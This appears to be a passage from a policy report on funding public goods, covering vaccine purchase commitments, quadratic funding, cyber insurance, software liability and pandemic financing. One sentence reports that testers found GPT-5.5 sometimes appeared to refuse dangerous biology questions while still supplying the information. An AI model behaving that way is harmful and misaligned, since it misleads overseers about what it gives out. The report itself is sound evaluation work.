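The best-known case concerns vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion, including $50 million from the foundation. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund paid them another $3.50 each for some of the early doses.

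Pfizer and GSK joined in 2010, each offering 30 million doses a year. That was 15 per cent of the annual target of 200 million, so each could earn 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. This was enough to add $3.50 to the price of about 64 million of the 300 million doses each company had promised over ten years.

By 2020 the programme had reached about 150 million children, and economists including Michael Kremer, one of its designers, estimated that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives. But both companies already had suitable vaccines in late development when the donors made their promise, so the case is better evidence that a commitment can expand supply than that it can create a new vaccine. The buyer must also describe the product in advance, which is difficult for a disease nobody has seen.

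### Giving only if others give

Under an assurance contract, the organiser collects pledges only if they reach a target. Kickstarter works this way. In 2013 the programmer Andrew Godwin used it to fund an improvement to Django, an open-source tool for building websites, and raised nearly £18,000 against a target of £2,500.

Refunding pledges when a campaign misses its target removes the fear of paying for half a repair, but people may still hold back in the hope that others will reach the target without them. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that if the campaign fails, those who pledged should also receive a bonus. Suppose ten clinics would each gain $3,000 from a shared repair that costs $20,000, and the contract needs all ten to pledge $2,000. If any clinic refuses, those that pledged get their money back plus $100. A clinic that pledges therefore gains $1,000 if all the others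 pledge and $100 if they don't. It gains nothing by refusing, so pledging is always better.

If all 200 clinics must take part, one refusal would ruin the plan, but requiring fewer would bring back free-riding. Someone must also fund the bonuses, and a donor is well suited to do so.

### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding uses a donor's money to match many small gifts, and gives more weight to the number of givers than to the size of each gift. Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018. If people give a project c₁ to cₙ, the project should receive

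F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The matching fund pays the difference between F and what people gave. Here are three projects that each raise $36.

| Project | Gifts | Sum of square roots | Total funding | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | One of $36 | 6 | $36 | $0 |
| Training | Four of $9 | 12 | $144 | $108 |
| Library review | Nine of $4 | 18 | $324 | $288 |

In theory, quadratic funding meets Samuelson's condition for the right amount of a public good, which is that the last dollar of funding is worth a total of one dollar to the people who benefit. Let S be the sum of the square roots of the contributions. One more dollar from a person who has given c raises total funding by S/√c dollars, so that person keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth √c/S dollars to them. Across everyone, these values add up to S/S, or one dollar.

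In practice the matching fund is limited. If it holds $198, half of the $396 total match under the formula, the training project gets $54 and the library $144. If the scanner's only supporter then splits the $36 among nine false accounts, the scanner looks as popular as the library. Each gets a match of about $83, and the match for training falls to $31. The scanner's $83 comes entirely from the other two projects, though its supporter still gave only $36.

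Checking identities stops false accounts, but not collusion. The supporter could give nine real friends $4 each to donate. Gitcoin has used quadratic funding since 2019, mostly for software connected with Ethereum. It checks for fake donors and can also reduce the match for groups whose members give to the same projects, but this reduction can penalise honest neighbours who care about the same things.

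Popularity is also a weak guide to security. Few people would have given even $4 to xz before the attack, because few knew they used it. The method suits projects that people know they use, and donors should let experts choose which hidden dependencies to fund.

### Can the Foundation judge its own company?

If a safety finding cut OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation's $130 billion stake would lose $1.3 billion, about 75 times the SecureBio grant. The two boards are also nearly the same. In June, all but one of the Foundation's directors had a vote on the company's board, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, sat on both. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of critics, questioned in comments to The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was independent of Altman.

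Taylor has argued that the charity's link to the company is useful because its wealth grows as the company succeeds. That explains the source of the money but does not answer the objection. A better reply is that much defensive work does not require judging OpenAI. SecureBio's system would flag an engineered virus no matter whose model had helped make it. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors, and a board committee can delay a model's release, a power ordinary donors lack.

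Recipients can protect their independence to some extent. SecureBio has another team that tests AI models, including OpenAI's, and the grant cannot pay for that team's work or restrict what it publishes. In April 2026, while the application was pending, the testers reported that GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse dangerous biology questions while still supplying the information. PICO California, a member of Aguilar's coalition, accepted $450,000 from the Foundation and said it would keep pressing for change.

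These examples reduce the worry that funders will openly pressure recipients, but they reveal little about the work that never gets funded. A foundation tied to OpenAI can comfortably pay for virus detection, but it has less reason to support a campaign for stricter liability or slower releases, and outsiders will not see the proposals it discourages. The company may also point to the grants when critics ask it to take costly precautions.

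Refusing the money can also delay or shrink defensive work. SecureBio's head of detection thought that avoiding OpenAI's money would have delayed the work by about six months, and that avoiding all donors with ties to AI companies would have forced a much smaller programme. Changing the terms makes more sense. The Foundation could sell some shares, appoint more directors with no role at the company, and give the money for evaluating AI models to an independent body for several years at a time. California set a precedent in the 1990s, when it made non-profit health insurers that became for-profit hand their wealth to separately governed foundations.

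### Who should set the priorities

Even a donor with no conflict of interest has no mandate from the public. Tax relief makes this more troubling. A rich American who gives away $1 million may save about a third of that sum in tax. Other taxpayers have to make up the difference or accept fewer services, so in effect they help pay for a priority they did not choose. Skilled staff are also scarce, so a large gift for defenses against engineered pathogens can draw laboratories away from diseases that kill people now.

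The political theorist Rob Reich makes this criticism in *Just Giving* (2018), but he also defends foundations on the grounds that they can run long, risky experiments that voters and customers would not support, and leave society to decide which results to adopt. That defence fits trials such as the far-UVC study much better than permanent services. A donor can fairly pay to find out whether three-day detection works in a few more cities. Legislators should decide whether to sequence a whole country's wastewater and who may see the results, since they would have to fund the work every year.

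## Getting insurers and liability law to pay for prevention

An insurer can recover money it spends on prevention by paying out less in claims, whereas a donor who pays for a defence rarely gets the money back. If a customer has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing $500,000 to an attack, covering that loss costs the insurer $10,000 a year on average. A precaution that halves the chance saves the insurer $5,000 a year. The insurer can therefore offer a discount of, say, $4,000, and a customer who can take the precaution for $3,000 saves $1,000.

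Insurance also gives customers a reason to take less care, because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making customers pay the first part of any loss, checking their security and turning away those who neglect it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when such measures outweigh the moral hazard. He sees the most room for improvement among customers who would otherwise take far too little care, such as small firms that would go bankrupt before paying for all the harm they caused. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.

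### From questionnaire to claim

A company that wants cyber insurance usually starts by filling in a questionnaire about its computers, backups and suppliers. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements and the international body of insurance supervisors, reports that the insurer may then scan the company's internet-facing systems for weaknesses and look up its security rating. The insurer then sets conditions, which commonly include multi-factor authentication, software that monitors each device, and reliable backups. The price depends on the expected loss, competition and the cost of reinsurance (insurance for insurers). Some insurers keep scanning after the sale and warn customers about new flaws.

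After an attack, the policy typically pays for investigators, lawyers, data recovery and lost income, and for claims by people whose data leaked. The insurer usually has specialist firms ready to help, but that help is least dependable when many customers need it at once. In late November, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reported that such firms were refusing new cases.

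A few policies tie the payment to patching. Under an optional clause from the insurer Chubb, customers have 45 days to fix a published flaw, after which they bear a growing share of any loss it causes. This gives customers a reason to install patches, which maintainers cannot do for them. But the average time attackers need to exploit a flaw has fallen to about 10 hours, according to the security company CrowdStrike, so a customer can meet the 45-day deadline and still be exposed to attack for about six weeks.

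Customers can also give false answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. Such cases are rare. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a submission to the US Treasury from a Washington think tank, argues that insurers have not used claims to hold customers to their promises because they fear losing either business or court cases.

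### Whether insurance makes customers safer

There is good evidence that some of the required controls work. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied Microsoft business accounts that showed suspicious activity and estimated that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of a takeover by 99 per cent, and by almost as much for accounts whose passwords had leaked. They work for Microsoft, which sells multi-factor authentication, and they counted account takeovers rather than insurance claims.

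Claims data show a smaller effect. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that had tightened their system settings and removed unneeded features were more than five times less likely to suffer an incident than companies that had not. Companies with multi-factor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer one, and the broker found that the measure helped only when a company used it everywhere that mattered. The British government says that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92 per cent fewer claims. Careful organisations are more likely to adopt such controls in the first place, so neither comparison proves that the controls caused the whole difference.

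Insurers may still not persuade anyone to adopt the controls. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, interviewed nine underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and at what price) in the Lloyd's of London market around 2019. An earlier study they reviewed found that 45 per cent of the pricing formulas filed with US regulators ignored security. One underwriter told them, "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs". Brokers, who earn a percentage of the premium, steered applicants towards the insurers that asked the fewest questions.

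Discounts were small partly because the expected losses were small. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses a median loss of $170,000 and a yearly probability of 1.5 per cent for information companies. Their product is $2,550 a year, so a control that halved the risk would justify a discount of only $1,275. The true average is higher because a few losses are very large, but Woods and Moore concluded that most controls cost far more than they save in premiums.

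As claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose during the pandemic, insurers raised prices, limited their cover for it and demanded stronger security controls. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that this created an opportunity for insurers who can price risk accurately and push customers towards better security. But insurers told Currat and colleagues that they expect a minimum level of security and that customers gain little by going beyond it. Insurance therefore seems to work more as an entry standard than as a continuing reward for improving security. An entry standard is useful for a weakest-link good like a county network, provided the weakest members buy insurance.

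Most firms don't have cyber insurance. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimates that 60 to 70 per cent of large companies in North America and Europe have it, compared with 40 to 50 per cent of medium-sized companies and 10 to 20 per cent of small ones. Munich Re, another reinsurer, found that a third of executives at the smallest firms did not know that cyber insurance existed. Firms that do buy it seem well covered. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that Willis, a broker that makes money by arranging such policies, examined 5,500 claims and found that insurance adequately covered more than 95 per cent of the average loss from a data breach.

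Cyber insurance prices have been falling, which should help small firms but may weaken the entry standard. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) gives a fall of 13 per cent in 2025 and about 5 per cent more by October 2026. Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026) summarises the state regulators' annual report. US insurers received 56,323 claims in 2025, a fifth more than the year before, and losses rose from 48.7 to 53 per cent of premiums. The number of policies grew by a third, but mostly through small amounts of cyber cover added to other business policies. These make up 63 per cent of cyber policies but bring in only 4 per cent of the premiums, which leaves little money for inspecting policyholders.

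Insurers that are competing for customers will hesitate to ask hard questions. They may soon get another chance to ask them, because the rating agency S&P thinks cyber insurance prices could rise in the second half of 2027, according to *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026).

### Ten insurers and one library

All these conditions concern the customer's own systems. An insurer can reward a clinic for turning on multi-factor authentication, but the clinic cannot do much about a flaw in a widely used software library.

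Suppose ten insurers each cover 100 companies, and all 1,000 companies use the same software library. There is a 2 per cent chance each year that attackers exploit a flaw in it and cost every company $1 million. Each insurer would then owe $100 million, so its expected cost is $2 million a year. A $5 million review of the library would halve the chance of an attack that year and cut each insurer's expected cost by $1 million.

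No insurer will pay $5 million for the review by itself to save $1 million. If all ten insurers share the cost, each pays $500,000 and comes out $500,000 ahead. But an insurer that refuses while the other nine pay keeps the full $1 million and can undercut them on price. Any six insurers would still gain by splitting the cost among themselves, so each insurer can hope to be one of the four that don't have to pay.

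The real market is even less concentrated. Chubb, the largest group in the regulators' figures, collected $629 million of the $7.46 billion in cyber premiums paid to US-based insurers in 2025. If its share of claims matches its share of premiums, Chubb keeps about 8 cents of every dollar that a shared repair saves those insurers. Even if all the world's insurers acted together, they would spend too little on prevention, because insurance covers only about 1 per cent of global cyber losses, according to an estimate cited by Currat and colleagues. At that rate, a repair that prevented $100 million of damage would save insurers roughly $1 million.

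Policies usually last a year, which further weakens insurers' incentive to pay for prevention. If a review keeps a library safer for five years, competition will soon force insurers to pass the later savings on to customers as lower premiums. The insurers then have no way to recover what they spent on the review.

A shared flaw also makes the risk harder to insure, because the companies' losses happen together. If the 1,000 companies faced separate 2 per cent risks, about 20 would have a loss each year, and total claims would exceed $35 million less than once in a thousand years. With the shared flaw, claims still average $20 million a year, but insurers pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. They have to hold enough capital for the bad year. European rules, for instance, require insurers to hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200, so they would need as much capital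 if the chance of disaster fell from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

Insurers have overcome this problem before, though not in software. In 1833 ten London insurance companies merged their private fire brigades into one, which also fought fires in uninsured buildings. A handful of companies in one city could easily see who was paying. After a huge warehouse fire in Tooley Street in 1861, the insurers told the government they could no longer bear the cost. Parliament created a public brigade and made the insurers contribute £35 a year for every £1 million of property they covered. American insurers have also funded Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment, and an institute that crash-tests cars.

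Cyber insurers pool some data through an industry body called CyberAcuView, but there is no well-documented case of one paying to repair open-source software. None of the seven companies behind the $12.5 million pool for open-source security is an insurer. Woods and Moore mention one insurer that ran a research subsidiary on information risks and closed it in the early 2000s. Even a compulsory contribution on the London model of just 0.1 per cent of US cyber premiums would raise about $9.5 million a year, well over what Alpha-Omega spent in 2025.

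### What policies leave out

Insurers have mostly refused to cover shared risks. Cyber policies commonly exclude war and failures of infrastructure such as power grids. Many pay for a supplier's outage only if they name that supplier or cover its type of service.

The war exclusion became important after NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments blamed on Russia, spread around the world in 2017. About 85 per cent of the insured losses fell on property policies that did not mention cyberattacks. Some insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023 in a case brought by the drug company Merck. Lloyd's now requires its insurers to explicitly exclude certain state-backed attacks, even outside a war. Courts may not yet have tested the new wording, and proving who was behind an attack can be very hard.

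AI has added another gap. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND researchers then read insurers' regulatory filings and found that some insurers exclude AI losses, while most have taken no position. If an insurer has taken no position, its customers may not learn whether they are covered until they make a claim.

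These exclusions mainly concern harm done by the customer's own AI systems. As of June, most cyber policies did not exclude AI, so a break-in by a criminal who used AI tools would usually still count as an ordinary attack. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", when they could set the standards under which they would insure AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such fears are exaggerated. They point out that liability policies already cover much AI-related harm, and expect dedicated AI insurance to start small and grow, as cyber insurance did.

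An exclusion removes moral hazard, because the customer bears the whole loss, but it also removes the insurer's reason to care whether the customer is safe.

### A government backstop

After the September 2001 attacks, insurers largely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government pays most of the insured losses above a threshold and can recover money later through a charge on policies. The programme expires at the end of 2027, and Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* reports bipartisan support for extending it by seven years. The programme would probably not help much with cyberattacks, because an attack qualifies only if it is dangerous to life, property or infrastructure and aims to coerce the public or the government, and most criminals only want money.

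FDD therefore wants a separate programme for the risks that cyber insurers already cover. Once losses across the industry passed a set level, each insurer would pay a fixed amount and a small share of the rest, and the government would pay the remainder up to a cap. Insurers would have to share anonymised data about attacks and victims' defences. BENS's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* (2024), from an association of business executives, instead proposes a pool for attacks that the war exclusions remove from coverage.

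A backstop creates moral hazard for insurers as well as their customers. Suppose in the library example the government paid 80 per cent of each insurer's losses above $40 million.

| | No backstop | With backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Each insurer's cost after an attack | $100 million | $52 million |
| Yearly saving to each from the review | $1 million | $520,000 |
| Net gain to each if all ten pay | $500,000 | $20,000 |
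| Net gain to each payer if one refuses | $444,000 | A loss of $36,000 |

The review is still worth as much to the public, but if one insurer refuses to contribute, it is now unprofitable for the other nine. A later charge on all policies would recover some public money but would not restore the insurers' incentive. The government could solve this by requiring insurers to contribute to shared repairs in return for the backstop. GAO has similarly advised that any federal programme should include security requirements or incentives.

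Current evidence doesn't support the main argument for a backstop, which is that insurers cannot spread shared risks and so offer too little cover at too high a price. Prices have fallen for years, investors bought more than $1.3 billion of bonds covering cyber catastrophes in 2025, and Currat and colleagues find that weak demand explains more of the gap in cover than weak supply. Woods and Moore recommended shelving the idea until insurers fell short. But if a catastrophe made insurers withdraw, as in 2001, Congress would have to design a programme in a hurry, so it would be sensible to settle the terms now.

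### Making sellers liable

Liability gives companies a financial reason, which they would otherwise lack, to prevent harm to other people and to buy insurance in case they cause it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. According to heise's *EU directive*, the manufacturer remains responsible for as long as it can supply updates, so it can be liable for failing to fix a known security flaw. People can bring claims for injuries that are slow to appear up to 25 years later. The old rules still apply to products already on the market. By June only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability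 Directive* (2026), so some will probably miss the deadline.

The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal files, so a family may have a claim if an insecure router let someone destroy its photographs. It does not cover a business's lost income, although business interruption accounts for about half the cost of ransomware in Munich Re's data. A hospital that had to cancel operations must rely on its contract or on other laws.

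In the United States, software licences usually disclaim liability, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, while shielding those that followed good practice. Congress has not passed such a law. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can hurt the people it is meant to protect by making insurance much more expensive, since customers ultimately pay the premiums.

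Liability could help fund prevention among the forty router makers in the earlier example, who all use the same compression library. Suppose flaws in the library cause $4 million of harm a year, and the makers now share liability for it equally, at $100,000 each. A $600,000 review that halved the harm would save each maker $50,000. Before the directive, the makers might have owed nothing and had no reason to want the review. Now they do, but each may still wait for others to pay for it. An insurer that covered thirteen of them would save $650,000, so it could pay for the review alone. Liability therefore works best with an insurer or trade association that can collect from many sellers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds a duty to repair flaws whether or not anyone has suffered harm.

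The argument against liability is that it could drive away volunteers, who could lose their homes over code they wrote for free. The directive largely avoids this by exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, the company is liable, not the volunteer. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial.

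A maintainer who starts to earn money may lose the exemption. Someone who gives the code away but sells support or a paid version has to find out whether the exemption still applies, and a cautious maintainer may decide to stay unpaid to be safe. That would hinder every attempt to pay for maintenance. A router maker that wants to fund a maintainer can reduce the risk by paying for working time instead of buying the software, and by agreeing in the contract to bear any claims over its routers.

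## Sharing the cost with countries that cannot pay

Insurance and liability raise money from people who can afford premiums or damages, so they do little for a country whose government can barely pay for clinics. In 2022 low-income countries spent an average of $3.50 a person on preparing for pandemics, compared with $122 in high-income countries, according to the G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025). Foreign sources provided 78 per cent of the spending in low-income countries.

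Rich countries have selfish reasons to help poorer ones pay. In 2026, Bundibugyo, a species of Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine, spread across the Democratic Republic of the Congo. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths by mid-September. If a clinic near the first cases recognises such a virus sooner, other countries have fewer infected travellers to find.

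The largest gaps in disease surveillance are often in places that governments cannot reach. The G20 High Level Independent Panel notes that some 210 million people lived in areas controlled or contested by armed groups in 2024. Another laboratory in Denmark would do little to detect an outbreak in these areas. The panel wants the Pandemic Fund, an international fund for preparedness, to reserve perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of its yearly grants for them and to pay aid organisations directly.

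Damage spreads through computer networks in a similar way. The NotPetya attack of 2017 began with a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software and cost the Danish shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. Better security at the small Ukrainian firm that made the software would have greatly benefited Denmark.

### Why each donor waits

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) that a country's willingness to pay for a global public good depends on how the efforts of different countries combine. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, any country able to deflect it would do so, because its own survival would justify the cost. The incentive to act alone is weaker for vaccine platforms. Glennerster and colleagues found that a US-only programme would pay for itself, but each rich country can still hope that another will build a platform first.

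Eradicating smallpox depended on the countries least able to eliminate it. The virus could return from anywhere that still had it, so no country could safely stop vaccinating until Somalia, the last country with natural cases, had eliminated it. The final campaign began in 1967 and cost about $300 million, of which foreign donors paid roughly a third. Rich countries have since saved more than that every year on vaccination and border checks, yet the campaign was often short of money.

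Most aid for surveillance is closer to a total-effort good. Each donor's contribution improves a few laboratories, but the donor's own citizens get only part of the benefit, so each donor gains by letting others pay.

Governments in poorer countries are also reluctant to pay for outbreak preparedness. Amanda Glassman, a member of the G20 panel, told CSIS that a minister with urgent needs will not naturally spend money preparing for an outbreak that may not happen this year, especially when neighbouring countries share the benefit. She thinks competing priorities are usually a bigger reason than debt, because the basic measures are cheap.

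### Four ways to divide the bill

Suppose three donors must raise $300 million for laboratories in countries that cannot pay for them. Donor C is a small trading hub with many flights from the region, so it benefits from the laboratories as much as Donor A, which is far larger.

| | National income | Expected gain | Bill by ability to pay | Bill by benefit received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | $6 trillion | $240 million | $180 million | $120 million |
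| Donor B | $3 trillion | $120 million | $90 million | $60 million |
| Donor C | $1 trillion | $240 million | $30 million | $120 million |

The laboratories are worth $600 million to the three donors combined, but no donor would pay for them alone. Each donor gains more than it pays under either rule. They can still spend years arguing over which rule to use, because C pays four times as much under one as under the other.

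The choice of rule matters more if a donor leaves. If A leaves, B and C together still gain $360 million from a $300 million project. If they divide the bill by income, B owes $225 million for a gain of $120 million and will leave too. If they divide it by benefit, B pays $100 million and C pays $200 million, and both still gain. As long as the donors' total gain exceeds the project's cost, dividing by benefit never charges a donor more than it gains. But each donor has a reason to understate its gain, whereas national income is easy to look up.

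Charging countries according to how much they contribute to the risk would apply the polluter-pays principle. For outbreaks this would probably backfire, since a government that expected a bill for reporting a new virus might hide the outbreak. The principle suits AI developers better, because they know what they have released and earn money from it.

Fixed shares spare countries from renegotiating every year, but they go out of date as economies grow or shrink. The World Health Organization (WHO) combines two of these rules. It sets members' dues mainly by national income, with a ceiling that limited the United States to 22 per cent of total dues. But most of its money comes from voluntary contributions, which have no such rule.

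The G20 High Level Independent Panel wants countries to pay into the Pandemic Fund according to their relative wealth, but also wants everyone who benefits to contribute. These two principles can produce very different bills. A reasonable compromise would set each donor's share by national income, then reduce it if an independent body estimated that the donor's gain was smaller than that share.

### The Pandemic Fund

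The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank since 2022, gives grants to low- and middle-income countries for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. Its supporters hoped for $10 billion a year. The G20 High Level Independent Panel reports that by July 2025 the fund had about $3 billion in pledges from 28 donors, and signed agreements for a little over $2 billion. In its first two rounds, the fund awarded $885 million to 47 projects in 75 countries, about 3 per cent of the $30 billion its supporters had hoped for over three years.

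Over its first two rounds, the Pandemic Fund received requests for about eight times what it granted. In the first round, 133 countries asked for over $2.5 billion, and in the second, 136 asked for over $4.5 billion when the Fund had $500 million to give (The Pandemic Fund, 2024). Countries may ask for more than they need when the money is free, but the ratio is high enough to suggest that the Fund turned down useful projects. Glassman told CSIS, for example, that only two of 19 applications supported by the Inter-American Development Bank had succeeded by December 2025.

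The Fund's grants have brought in more than $6 billion of other money, or about $7 for every dollar granted. That figure includes both international co-financing and the recipients' own investment. It overstates the Fund's effect if some of the spending would have happened anyway. Development banks also often lend their share, so a country that borrows to build a laboratory has to repay the full loan even though the laboratory also protects its neighbours.

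The panel proposes that the World Bank give the Fund a small standing share of the Bank's own resources, so that the Fund has a steadier income and doesn't have to ask parliaments for money every few years. But the Bank also uses its income to help poor countries with schools, roads and clinics, so the proposal could move money from one kind of help for the poor to another. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025), from a separate group set up during Covid, argues that international money for preparedness should be added to development aid, not taken from it. That is fair, because rich countries are partly buying protection for themselves.

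### How much the world needs

In 2021 the G20 panel called for at least $75 billion of extra international funding over five years, or $15 billion a year (summarised in G20, 2021). *Closing the Deal* (2026), a review by the University of Leeds project REPPARE, gives the panel's 2021 estimate as at least $34 billion a year. The $34 billion figure probably includes extra money that countries were to raise at home.

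The G20 High Level Independent Panel kept the $15 billion in its 2025 revision and added a national target of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of economic output. Worldwide, this comes to between $110 billion and $220 billion a year, including the $15 billion. The panel also added the separate target for defence budgets, which it puts at $12 billion to $25 billion a year.

The lower end of the worldwide range is close to what the world was spending before Covid, and that spending left it badly prepared. The panel acknowledges this and calls the range a bare minimum. Most of the earlier spending was in rich countries, so a worldwide total can look adequate while the largest gaps remain.

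The new target cannot replace aid either. For a low-income country that produces $800 a person each year, the target of 0.2 per cent comes to $1.60 a person. In 2022 such countries received about $2.70 a person from abroad for preparedness and spent about 80 cents of their own. A country that doubled its own spending to meet the target would still have less to spend on preparedness if the foreign money stopped.

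### Vaccines before and during an outbreak

CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, pays for early work on vaccines that companies have little reason to develop. Its plan for 2027 to 2031 would cost $3.6 billion. Devex reports that CEPI started with $1.1 billion of that, partly carried over from earlier funding, and is seeking the other $2.5 billion.

In September 2026 Norway pledged $106 million and Britain up to £100 million ($134 million), according to CEPI (2026). Together these pledges come to at most $240 million, just under a tenth of what CEPI is seeking. Britain's pledge is less than the £160 million it promised for the previous plan. Ethiopia also promised to keep contributing. CEPI has announced support from the European Union and Singapore as well, so the final total may be much higher.

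CEPI is backing five vaccine candidates against Bundibugyo, but somebody also has to buy, store and deliver any vaccine that works. The panel's co-chairs warned in June that there is no permanent source of money for this, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High-Level Independent Panel on Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response*.

Beth Cameron, who advises the panel, told CSIS that poor countries could not order Covid vaccines early because they were not allowed to buy a product that no regulator had approved. Rich countries ordered several candidate vaccines, accepting that some would fail. The panel wants development banks to let poorer countries take the same risk. Nine of the Inter-American Development Bank's 26 borrowing members have already arranged loans in advance for health emergencies.

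### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Countries that cannot contribute cash may have virus samples that vaccine makers need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement on pandemic flu. Companies that use the WHO's flu network now pay the WHO a total of $28 million a year, and vaccine makers sign contracts promising it some of their production in a pandemic.

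The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, would extend this idea to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO and donate at least half of that. But countries cannot ratify the agreement until they agree on an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. They missed their deadline of May 2026, and WHO (2026) announced that they needed up to another year.

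The main dispute is over contracts. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that nearly every regional group at the September talks wanted standard contracts with manufacturers, while the European Union opposed what its negotiator called a "transactional approach". African countries propose keeping samples and data under national or regional control at all times, and requiring companies to accept the terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. Algeria, speaking for the African countries in November, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

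Opponents of strict contracts can reply that a company may get a virus's genetic sequence elsewhere, and that any delay in sharing leads to deaths. Pakistan answered that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access. The developing countries have the better case if companies sign before an outbreak, as they do for flu, because the contracts then cause no delay when a new virus appears. The objection about delay is much stronger if each company has to negotiate after the first cases.

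Contracts could also bind an American manufacturer that wants the samples, even though the United States is outside the WHO and has not joined the agreement.

After two weeks of negotiations in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, so poorer countries cannot count on its vaccines for some time. Political support seems broad. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics in October with only three votes against (Cullinan, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, 2026), though a government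 can vote for a declaration without spending any money.

### When the largest donor pulls back

The United States left the WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. It had been the largest donor, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. The United States had also pledged about a third of the Pandemic Fund's money, so the Fund is exposed to the wider American aid cuts.

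Other donors have not filled the gap. The Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, asked for $18 billion in 2025 and received pledges of $11.3 billion, down from $15.7 billion in the previous round, according to figures given at CSIS. The American pledge fell from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, but the American share rose from 38 to 41 per cent because the other donors together cut even more. This is the opposite of a simple free-riding model, in which other donors give more when a large donor gives less. Donors may be copying each other's cuts, as players do in public-goods experiments, or they may all face similar budget pressure.

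The withdrawal is not complete. Cameron said the United States was still working with CEPI and the Pandemic Fund but was wary of dealing with the WHO directly. CEPI and the Pandemic Fund can distribute American money, but they can't replace the WHO in collecting outbreak reports from nearly every government.

*Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (Cullinan, 2026) cites a projection that health aid could be more than 25 per cent below its 2024 level by 2030. Coefficient Giving has started a fund of at least $165 million over three years to help recipient countries adapt. If the money were divided equally among the 75 countries in the Pandemic Fund's first two rounds, each would get about $730,000 a year.

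### Cyber aid that comes after the attack

No cyber defence fund is nearly as large as those for health. The World Bank started a cybersecurity trust fund in 2021, with Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands as its first donors. It pays for assessments, advice and training. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, founded in The Hague in 2015, mainly connects countries that need help to governments and companies that offer it, and has little money to give.

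Larger sums have followed emergencies. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other public bodies, disrupting tax collection and customs. The president declared a national emergency. By one estimate, businesses lost $30 million a day. In March 2023, eleven months after the attack, the United States announced $25 million of cyber aid, less than the estimated losses for one day.

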